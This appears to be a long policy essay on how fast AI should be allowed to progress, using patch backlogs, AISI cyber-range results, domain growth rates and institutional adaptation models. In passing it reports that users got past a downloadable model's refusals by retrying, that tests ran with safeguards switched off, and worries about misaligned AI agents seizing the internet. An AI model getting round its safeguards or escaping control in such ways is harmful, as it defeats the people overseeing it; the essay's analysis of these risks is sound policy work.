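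Cyber defence has the best data, mostly from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. They found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks. Anthropic reported that progress in software security used to be limited by how quickly people could find flaws, but was now limited by how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them.

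The company also scans open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The May figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026), a software security project. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
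| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. Yet the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, so anyone tracking only that share would have thought the maintainers were catching up.

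Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw is just as misleading. By May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and the average presumably excludes the rest. An analyst could therefore estimate these maintainers' lag at either two weeks or four years.

The recorded backlog overstates the work left. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and some flaws are not worth fixing. The security company VulnCheck examined the project's records after five months and found many discrepancies. But even if every unchecked report were false, patching the remaining flaws would take about a year at the recent rate.

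It is unclear how long this backlog will limit the pace. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. It also reports that in November Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the flood of patches had peaked, while Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, expected a "vulnerability tsunami" within months. Patching is a temporary limit if AI is mostly clearing out old mistakes, but the limit will last if every stronger model finds flaws that earlier models missed.

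The range for regulation is wide because some laws demand much more than others, and California's lighter duties may not be enough to stop a careless developer. Anthropic invited evaluators in, but only a law could make an unwilling developer admit them, so evaluating that developer has to wait for the legislature.

Workers are by far the slowest to adapt. The 37-year figure, from Lehr and Restrepo, measures how quickly people left routine jobs and is weak evidence of how quickly they could retrain with help. Workers' deficit may also be the easiest to tolerate, because a government can support someone between jobs. Evaluators and security teams adapt much faster, but they are stronger candidates for the limiting institution because if they fall behind, a dangerous model or an attacker can get through before anyone can respond.

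### Does the rule become a halt?

Critics can object that any long list will include an institution that needs a generation to adapt, so the speed limit would amount to a halt. Workers in routine jobs, for example, adapt with a time constant of 37 years. If people tolerated a deficit of one tenfold increase in the time horizon, that time constant would permit the horizon to grow only about 6% a year, compared with about tenfold a year in late 2026.

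Arms control raises the same problem. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the systems for verifying weapons treaties took decades to build, and that "We don't have that long." A global slowdown would need such a system to catch cheats, so waiting until it exists to slow down would defeat the purpose. Amodei supports pacing but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Anyone who agrees with him needs a good reason to exclude the slowest institutions when setting the pace.

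Some institutions may not need to limit the pace of AI progress, because society can repair the damage when they fall behind. A government can compensate a worker who loses a job to AI, but nobody can take back a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Counting only institutions whose failures are irreparable excludes most workplaces. However, repair often depends on another institution that may also fall short, as the US programme for workers hurt by trade did.

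The shorter list may still lead to a halt. If the irreparable failure is losing control of AI, and researchers need 20 years to learn how to prevent it, the permitted rate is close to zero. Someone who accepts this test would have to accept the halt or argue that the risk is small enough to take.

Another way to avoid the limit is to have some other method do the slow institution's job in the meantime. Anthropic recommends measures such as multi-factor authentication and detailed logs, which protect a network even when a patch is late. David Sacks suggested that liability could similarly stand in for regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but not enough, because companies' incentives don't match the public's. Courts can also award damages only after the harm, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that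 costs more than the company is worth.

AI can write patches for overworked programmers, but if about half the patches fail, people have to check every one, and they were already short of time to check the reports. Anthropic reported that its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, but companies fixing their own code work faster than volunteers anyway, and the count doesn't show how many patches worked. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* describes an experiment with six known flaws, in which many of the AI-written patches failed, changed how the software behaved or introduced new flaws. Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, interviewed a researcher who had studied the same problem. Six flaws is a small sample, and later models may do better.

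The remaining option is to pay for more capacity. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found. Few volunteer projects could afford this, and some maintainers instead asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Slower reporting gives them time to design patches, but attackers could find the same flaws with another model and exploit them in the meantime.

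More staff can't remove every delay. A legislature still has to hold hearings and votes, and an expert still takes years to train. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) reports that the journalist Nicole Perlroth put the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation at minus seven days. If that is right, attackers exploit many flaws before defenders hear of them, and no number of patching staff could respond in time.

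Faster patching can also cause new failures. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple within about a week. Banks and the NSA reportedly blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). The report relied on anonymous sources, but the explanation is plausible. Former security officials similarly warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). If they are right, easing the shortage of patches has revealed that there is too little time to test them.

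These replies can keep a limit on the pace of AI progress from becoming a halt, but none justifies excluding slow institutions as a group. Excluding any one of them requires evidence that someone else can do its job, or that the damage can be repaired and someone will pay for the repair.

### Choosing an institution means choosing a risk

People who fear losing control of AI tend to want progress to wait for alignment research and outside evaluators. Those who fear cyberattacks want it to wait for security teams, and those who fear unemployment want it to wait for retraining. They could all follow the same procedure correctly and get very different target rates.

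Anthropic's statements show how the choice can shift. In June 2026 the company wanted the option to slow down so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up, according to Scientific American. Societal structures could include courts, schools and labour markets. In September Amodei gave the public's need for time to deliberate as one reason for pacing, but his main worry was that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The five principles for legislation he published in November cover risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing, but none of them makes progress depend on courts, schools or retraining.

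Waiting only for evaluators is defensible if losing control of AI is the worst danger, but it permits much faster progress. Anyone who takes this approach should acknowledge that they have decided job losses do not justify slowing AI.

A leading company has an incentive to name an institution it already works well with. Karpf pointed out that when Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a rule that made every company wait for them would require more new work from its rivals. Tom's Hardware quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the company's June statement was "a genuine call to slow down".

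Anthropic has accepted some delay. Parekh reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that its shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced this and the 14-day wait. Investors evidently didn't expect the measures to cost the company much, but one morning's share price is weak evidence of its motives.

Other parties can also misuse the choice of institution. An opponent of pacing can name the slowest one to make any speed limit look like a halt, and a developer that has fallen behind can do the same to hold back the leader. The evidence on patching also comes from interested parties, since Anthropic sells a tool for fixing the flaws its models find.

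A government could make such manipulation harder by publishing the full list of institutions, the rate each one permits, and its reason for every removal. Outsiders could then see how much each removal raised the limit. In the example of the legislature and the security team, removing the team would raise the limit from 2 units a year to 3, so a developer that profits from speed would have an incentive to argue that somebody else could do the team's job.

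## Setting a pace when AI improves unevenly across domains

Searching for a limiting institution produces one rate for AI as a whole. But AI improves much faster at some kinds of work than at others, so a security team and a road agency face different speeds of progress in the same year. A single rate can be dangerously high for one and needlessly low for the other.

### Growth rates by domain

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) estimates AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, for several kinds of work. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* makes a similar estimate for hacking and comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. The table converts the doubling times from both into growth per year.

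| Domain | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Maths contests | about 3 months | 16-fold |
| Software, science questions and other reasoning | 2 to 6 months | 4- to 64-fold |
| Hacking, late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | about 6-fold |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | similar to software | similar to software |
| Tesla's self-driving software | about 20 months | 1.5-fold |

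If the organisers of a maths contest and a road agency each had a fixed two-year delay, the organisers would trail AI by a factor of 256 and the agency by a factor of 2.3.

AI can also start later in one domain and then improve just as fast. In 2025, the tasks AI could complete on websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter than those it could complete in software development, but their length was growing at a similar rate. That put AI's use of websites and desktop programs about two years behind its software development. Institutions in the later domain have more time to prepare, but they will probably face the same pace of change once AI becomes useful there.

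METR warns that each estimate is noisy, partly because many benchmarks have no measured human times. The benchmarks also leave out most of the skills used in nursing and management, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The full range is therefore probably wider than the table shows. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

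An AI's skill also varies within a single domain. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of technical tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Hacking compared with open-ended work

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first success on The Last Ones, one of the institute's cyber ranges, in April 2026. The range simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

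By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the range took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to beat it. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders fought back, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so breaking into a well-guarded company would be harder.

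Progress on open-ended work looks slower. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

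Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The models have also changed since Kirgis and colleagues ran their tests with Claude Opus 4.8 and repeated one with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which its successors beat every time, and the same could happen in research.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones, but AI can already do some open-ended tasks. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. The paper advises app stores to prepare for large numbers of spam submissions, so even a modest skill can require an institution to adapt.

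Robots are much further behind. They succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to 2026 AI Index figures cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

Chatbots also still make mistakes on simple questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date in an October sample, and that 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline or go on the wrong day. Claude made such errors in one answer in three and ChatGPT in one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). A single sample can't show how fast chatbots are improving, but it does show that an election office and a security team face very different problems.

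### Why some skills advance faster

Developers can most easily train a model on work that a computer can check. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program marks each of the model's attempts right or wrong, so a developer can run as many attempts as it can afford. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the fields that suit this method, including mathematics (with proof checkers), code (with automatic tests), formal logic and games. Hacking also suits it, because a program can check whether the attacker got in.

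*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) explains differences within science in a similar way. Progress can be fast in parts of mathematics and computing, where results are easy to check, while open-ended theory still takes a lot of work to verify. METR adds that benchmark tasks nearly always take little effort to score, which makes it easy for developers to improve performance on them.

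The voting errors fit this explanation less well, because a computer could check most answers about deadlines against official records. Voting rules differ from place to place and change often. The large gap between Claude and ChatGPT suggests that accuracy depends heavily on how a developer handles current information.

Slow progress in a domain can still create a lot of work for its institutions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contrasts mathematical proofs, which people can check without knowing how an AI found them, with thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects. If AI doubles the number of promising drugs, a regulator may need years of extra trials, whereas a journal can check twice as many computer-checkable proofs almost immediately.

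### How an average can stay under its cap

The next table shows four invented domains, each with one institution that has a fixed delay. The unit of progress is a tenfold increase in the time horizon.

| Domain and institution | Progress per year | Lag in years | Deficit | Tolerated deficit | Permitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (security team) | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Contracts (courts) | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
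| Medical advice (health regulator) | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Driving (road agency) | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A cap on average progress can leave one institution too far behind. The four permitted rates average 0.6, so a government might reasonably cap average progress at 0.6 a year. Actual progress averages 0.55, which is under the cap, but the security team's deficit is twice what people will tolerate, while the other three institutions are below their limits.

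Changing the weights can change whether average progress exceeds the cap, even if nothing about AI or the security team changes. With equal weights, hacking counts for 25% of the average. If it counts for 30% and the other domains share the rest equally, average progress rises to 0.62 and exceeds the cap. Recalculating the cap with the new weights raises it only to about 0.61, so progress is still too fast. If hacking counts for 10%, average progress is 0.34, and AI could speed up considerably before anyone had to act.

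### Four ways to set the limit

A government could cap progress in whichever domain is advancing fastest. In the example, that would solve the problem by slowing hacking. But if progress in driving rose from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, it would exceed the road agency's limit even though driving was still advancing far more slowly than hacking. The fastest domain may also be fairly harmless. AI's doubling time is shorter in maths contests than in hacking, and few people would slow all of AI to help contest organisers.

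Separate caps avoid this mistake because each institution's permitted rate applies only to its own domain. However, they require an up-to-date test for every domain, and AISI's hardest hacking test was too easy for the newest models the first time AISI used it on them. More tests also make false alarms more likely. If a regulator has 20 tests and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 64%. Separate caps also don't cover skills that nobody has thought to test.

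A weighted basket, like the one a commenter suggested to Nardo, combines progress in all domains into one number. Statistical offices build price indices this way, weighting each price by how much households spend on the item. That works because money a family saves on bread can pay for petrol. But slow progress in contracts doesn't offset fast progress in hacking, because courts can't use their spare time to patch hospital software. Weighting domains by their share of the economy would probably hide fast progress in hacking even more, since security is a small industry. Developers could also comply with the target by moving their effort from heavily weighted skills to lightly weighted ones.

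The remaining option is a general cap on AI progress with extra thresholds for the most dangerous domains. OpenAI already has such a threshold for hacking, called "Critical". A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. When the company could not rule out that an upcoming model had reached this level, it tested its safeguards and security controls more heavily. In November 2026, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating, so crossing the threshold did not stop the release.

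Thresholds also mark a level of skill rather than a rate of progress. Models' hacking ability could rise as fast as the general cap allowed, and the security team might get no warning until a model crossed the threshold. A government could reduce this problem by setting a lower threshold at which preparations must begin. Thresholds still seem the most practical of the four options because they require detailed tests only in the few domains where an institution's failure would be irreparable.

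### One model with many skills

Separate caps and thresholds work best if developers can slow one skill without slowing the others, which is difficult when one general model has all of them. AISI sees hacking ability increasingly as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Consistent with this, AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking was close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's data on software.

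If the skills in the example all improved at the same rate, halving progress in hacking to protect the security team would also halve progress in contracts and medical advice, where the institutions could have handled faster progress. Driving might not slow down, since a self-driving car can run on a separate model. The benefits lost by protecting the security team therefore depend on how many useful skills slow down along with hacking.

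Developers could try to remove a dangerous skill by leaving material about it out of the training data, or by training a finished model to forget it. This is more promising for skills that depend on rare facts, such as making a particular pathogen more infectious, than for hacking, which depends on understanding code. Finding a flaw to exploit is much the same work as finding one to fix, so a model that couldn't hack would probably be of little use to a security team.

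Safeguards are meant to block the use of a model's hacking skill, but they don't remove it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that its results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. A cap on hacking would therefore have to specify whether it covers the model's underlying skill or its performance with safeguards on. Safeguards may be enough to protect the public from ordinary customers, but they are little help if someone steals the model or the developer's own agents misbehave in a test.

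Restricted release gives defenders a new model before attackers can get one. Suppose the security team in the example gets each model four months early. With a lag of six months, it is then two months behind the attackers, and its deficit falls from 0.8 to about 0.27, within the tolerated 0.4. A head start of three months would be just enough, and would protect the team as much as halving the speed of progress in hacking would. Courts and patients would still get the full benefit of faster AI.

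The head start lasts only until attackers have an equally good model. AISI found that freely downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap has since narrowed. The Decoder puts it at about four months. Safeguards that depend on controlling access don't carry over to these models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, sometimes refused to take software apart, but users could get past the refusal by trying again. If the gap fell to two months, the team's deficit would rise to 0.53 and exceed the limit. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps.

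Defenders may not be able to use the whole head start either. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. But by September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. A large security deficit is a serious risk, but it doesn't translate directly into damage.

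### Sudden jumps

Some skills improve too abruptly for an annual rate to describe them well. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Estimates of the trend have changed almost as quickly. In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time for hacking at 8 months, or 2.8-fold growth a year. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost 6-fold a year, and the next two models it reported on were well ahead of even that trend.

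Part of the suddenness comes from counting only complete attacks as successes. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and a model must complete them all to beat it. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each step, independently of the others, it finishes the whole attack 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 72% of the time. Results on this range were smoother when AISI counted completed steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 and never finished, while Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 and finished three times in ten.

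The security company Irregular also found uneven gains between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any of the most difficult. These gains are large, but much less abrupt than the jump from no successes to a perfect record on Zero Energy.

The abrupt measure may matter more to the institution, however. An attacker who completes only half the steps may do little damage, but completing them all gives the attacker control of the network. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

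A large jump in AI progress can push an institution's deficit above the tolerated level even when the annual rate is within its limit. The security team in the example can handle progress of 0.8 a year. If one model delivers all of it each January, the team's deficit is 0.8 until July, twice the tolerated level, and then zero until the next January. If a model in January and another in July each add 0.4, the deficit never exceeds 0.4. A pacing policy therefore needs to limit the size of each step as well as the yearly total. For an institution with a fixed delay, no single step can be larger than the tolerated deficit.

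Limiting the step size requires noticing a jump while it is happening, and testing only at each new release would be too late. After AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview, a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and completed a second range that the earlier version had failed. Evaluators would have to test models repeatedly during training and track partial progress, such as the number of steps completed.

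Regulators would also have to set thresholds low enough to allow for the next jump. Suppose a regulator had decided to act when a model solved half of Irregular's easy challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 14%, would have looked safely below the threshold, and GPT-6 Astra would already have been above it. To get a warning one model earlier, the regulator would have had to set the threshold at 14% or lower, where the model still failed most of the time.

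## Whether past lags predict adaptation to faster change

Most recorded lags come from periods when technology changed much more slowly than AI does now. Dividing a tolerated deficit by an old lag assumes that the institution would take just as long if change came ten times faster. It might take less time because the problem is more urgent, or more time because it has too much to do.

### The Lucas critique

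The economist Robert Lucas raised a similar problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists were using statistical models of past behaviour to predict the effects of new policies, and some of these models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Lucas argued that people act on their expectations, so a policy that changes those expectations also changes the relationships in the model. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

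His easiest example was consumer spending, which depends on the income people expect over many years. People save much of a one-off bonus but spend most of a pay rise they expect to last. An economist who had studied only bonuses would badly underestimate how much a permanent tax cut would raise spending.

Lucas accepted that the same models could forecast the near future well. Similarly, an agency's average lag last year may predict next year's lag well if AI keeps progressing at its present speed, but poorly if AI progresses five times faster.

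A pacing policy could itself change the lag. If developers have to wait until a legislature has acted, the legislature has less reason to hurry, and a lag measured before the policy began would be too short. But Lucas's critique was about people who are free to change their plans, and a court with a fixed budget and fixed procedures may have little freedom to respond to what it expects. The critique is a reason to doubt that an old lag still holds, but we can't predict from it whether the new one will be longer or shorter.

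### Response elasticity

One number can describe how an institution reacts to speed. Its response elasticity, e, is the percentage by which its lag shortens when change speeds up by 1%. If the lag was L₀ when technology advanced by g₀ units a year, the lag at a new speed g is:

L = L₀ × (g/g₀)^(−e)

The deficit is the speed multiplied by the lag, so:

D = g₀L₀ × (g/g₀)^(1−e)

If e = 0, the lag stays the same as AI progress speeds up, so past lags predict future ones well. If e = 1, doubling the speed halves the lag, so the deficit is the same at any speed. If e is below 0, faster progress slows the institution down, and its deficit grows by a larger proportion than the speed of AI does.

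Suppose an agency lagged two years behind technology that advanced 1 unit a year, which left it 2 units behind. Suppose also that AI now advances 4 units a year and the government will tolerate the agency being 4 units behind.

| Response elasticity | Lag at the new speed | Deficit at the new speed | Maximum rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 4 units | 4 units a year |
| 0 | 2 years | 8 units | 2 units a year |
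| −0.5 | 4 years | 16 units | 1.6 units a year |

If e is below 1, the maximum rate is g₀ × (D∗/D₀)^(1/(1−e)), where D∗ is the tolerated deficit and D₀ is the past one. If the government tolerates only the past deficit, the maximum rate is the past rate, g₀, whatever e is. The elasticity matters more the further the tolerated deficit exceeds the past one. If the government tolerated 20 units, ten times the past deficit, the maximum would be 100 units a year at e = 0.5, 10 at e = 0, and 4.6 at e = −0.5.

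The elasticity also affects how much a slowdown helps. Halving the speed of AI progress cuts the deficit by 65% at e = −0.5, because the agency has less to do and works faster. At e = 0.5 it cuts the deficit by only 29%, because the agency works more slowly.

A single value of e may hold only over a narrow range of speeds. In the earlier queueing model of a team that handles 100 cases a year, e is −1 at half capacity and −19 at 95% capacity.

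### When institutions speed up

The authorisation of Covid-19 vaccines is the best-known case of an institution acting faster under pressure. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech applied for emergency authorisation in the United States on 20 November, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted it on 11 December. Developing a vaccine usually takes about ten years, and the previous record, for mumps in the 1960s, was about four. The FDA normally aims to review a new vaccine in 8 to 12 months, but it made this decision in three weeks.

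Part of the speed came from requiring less evidence. For emergency use, the FDA accepted about two months of safety data after the second dose. It gave full approval on 23 August 2021, when longer follow-up was available. The regulator's lag was therefore either three weeks or nine months, depending on which decision counts as the end. The start is also debatable, since researchers had worked on coronaviruses and the vaccine's technology for many years before the pandemic.

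This case doesn't give a value for e, because nobody can say how many times faster the pandemic moved than the diseases the FDA usually deals with. The FDA also gave a handful of vaccines priority over other work, which it couldn't do for every product at once. If AI keeps producing new problems every month, an agency that prioritizes each one this way will soon run out of other work to postpone.

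Some responses to AI in 2026 were also quick. Outside evaluators started work at Anthropic within three months, and the FRONTIER Act went from draft to formal bill in seven weeks. In November the security start-up Calif announced that AI had helped it find a flaw in Java, a programming language that many big companies depend on. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in the same week Java's owner, Oracle, released a fix and US authorities urged organisations to install it.

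In each of these cases, one organisation or a few people could complete the step without waiting for many others. Suppose a new law takes six years, two for drafting and four for hearings, votes and setting up an agency. If AI moves four times faster and only the drafting speeds up to match, the law takes 4.5 years, which gives an elasticity of about 0.2 for the whole process. If AI moves 16 times faster, the law still takes 4.1 years and the elasticity falls to about 0.14. Researchers who measured e during a modest speed-up would therefore overestimate how much the legislature would adapt during a large one.

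### What haste costs

The official explanations link only one of the five best-known outages of November 2026 to a rushed patch for a flaw found by AI, though people often cite that month's outages as evidence that rushing such patches breaks things.

| Outage | Official explanation | Official link to security patches |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 11 November | A failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer | None; Microsoft said AI was not the cause and did not say what the fix was for |
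| Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November | A malfunction in its network | None |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | None |
| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | None |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | Routine maintenance | Yes, from the director of national intelligence |

The NSA described its outage as a temporary problem "during scheduled routine maintenance", according to Toropin and Tucker (2026), in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after the agency patched flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that an urgent alert about PHP had gone out in October and that AI had helped find the flaws. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified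 internal network*, quotes a source who confirmed Clayton's account, but adds that it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw behind the NSA's maintenance.

The NSA closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening and staggered their arrival the next day, but its critical work continued. The government said there was no indication that the recent outages were connected or that attackers had caused them.

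In *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, the journalist Zack Whittaker (2026) blames outages on decades of underinvestment and technical debt, meaning old software shortcuts that nobody has fixed. This is compatible with Clayton's account, since a neglected system is more likely to break when somebody patches it in a hurry.

Waiting to install security patches also carries risks. Google reported in November that attackers were using AI to analyse patches and find the flaws they fix, so every published patch increases the danger to those who have not installed it. An organisation may be right to install patches quickly even if it expects some to fail.

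An estimate of e should include the time spent repairing rushed work. If work arrives four times faster and a security team cuts its lag from eight weeks to four, the elasticity appears to be 0.5. But if a third of the team's fixes then need another six weeks of repairs, the average lag is six weeks and the elasticity is only about 0.2.

### Breaking points

So far, faster change has made institutions trail further behind, but they have kept adapting. Some systems, however, stop adapting altogether when their surroundings change too fast. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) used climate models to study this in *Tipping points in open systems* and called it rate-induced tipping. Such a system can survive a large change if it is slow, but not if the same change is fast.

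Their simplest model is the proportional response from the bathtub calculation, in which the deficit settles at gT. But if the deficit reaches a certain size, R, the system can no longer keep up. The maximum safe rate is therefore R/T. This has the same form as the earlier D∗/T, but R is a property of the system, whereas a government chooses D∗.

In another of their examples, the system's pull towards the target weakens as the gap grows. Translated into the terms of the bathtub model, the work completed each year is:

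a = (D/T) × (1 − D/R)

An agency might behave like this if a moderate backlog brings overtime and extra money but a very large one drives experienced staff away. Its output rises until the deficit reaches half of R, then falls to zero at R. The highest rate it can withstand is R/(4T), a quarter of what the simpler formula gives.

For an agency with a time constant of two years and a breaking point of 16 units, the simple formula gives a limit of 8 units of AI progress a year, but the true limit is 2. If AI advances by 36 units over 24 years, the agency's deficit stays below 4. If AI advances by the same amount in 12 years, the deficit reaches 16 after about 11 years, and the agency then falls further behind even if AI progress stops. A pause in year 10 would have prevented this.

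The early signs of this are faint. At 3 units a year, the agency is 4.1 units behind after two years. An agency with an ordinary proportional response would then be 3.8 units behind, and its deficit would level off at 6.

*Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) found the same behaviour in models of an ecosystem, an ocean current and an electricity grid. In its simple illustrative model, the critical rate was lower when the total change was larger. Reversing a change too quickly could also make a system tip. A government that abruptly withdrew an AI system after hospitals had reorganised around it might do similar damage, so a pacing policy may also need to limit how quickly restrictions take effect.

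*Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) explains that a system can tip when outside conditions change too fast, even if it would settle down at every fixed level of those conditions. A school that eventually copes with each generation of AI may still fail if three generations arrive in a year. Testing an institution at one fixed level of AI after another would miss this danger.

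The mathematics is easier to apply to institutions than the evidence is. WTW's *The potential for rate induced climate tipping points in insurance markets* (2023) applies the idea to insurers by analogy, without measuring a critical rate. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), even in ecology the critical rate may be a range instead of a sharp threshold, and faster change is not always worse.

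Institutions can also avoid collapse by doing less. When NIST couldn't keep up with reported software flaws, it stopped analysing many of them, and overloaded agencies in Europe neglected some duties to protect others. An agency's breaking point may therefore look like a quiet drop in standards, so anyone looking for one would have to measure the quality of the work as well as its speed.

### Evolutionary rescue

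Biologists have directly tested how the speed of change affects survival, which nobody can do with legislatures. Macmillan's *Apply What You've Learned* describes an experiment on evolutionary rescue, which happens when a population that would otherwise die out evolves quickly enough to survive. In the experiment, 1,255 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* all ended at the same dose of an antibiotic, but some reached it almost at once, some halfway through, and some only at the end. Populations were more likely to die out when the dose rose suddenly.

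The University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013) gives two reasons why bacteria adapt better to slower change. First, more bacteria stay alive to produce a useful mutation. Second, some mutations help only at low doses but allow the bacteria to gain another mutation that protects them at high doses. Bacteria exposed to the full dose at once had no time to gain the low-dose mutation first, so they depended on single mutations.

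This is relevant to the dispute over Nardo's cap, in which a commenter compared firms to countries that skipped landlines. The bacteria could not skip the intermediate stage, and an institution may not be able to either if it needs experience with weak AI to handle strong AI. For example, a court that has never dealt with an AI-forged document may struggle when half the evidence in a case is suspect. But unlike bacteria, institutions can copy solutions from one another and plan for stronger AI than they have yet encountered.

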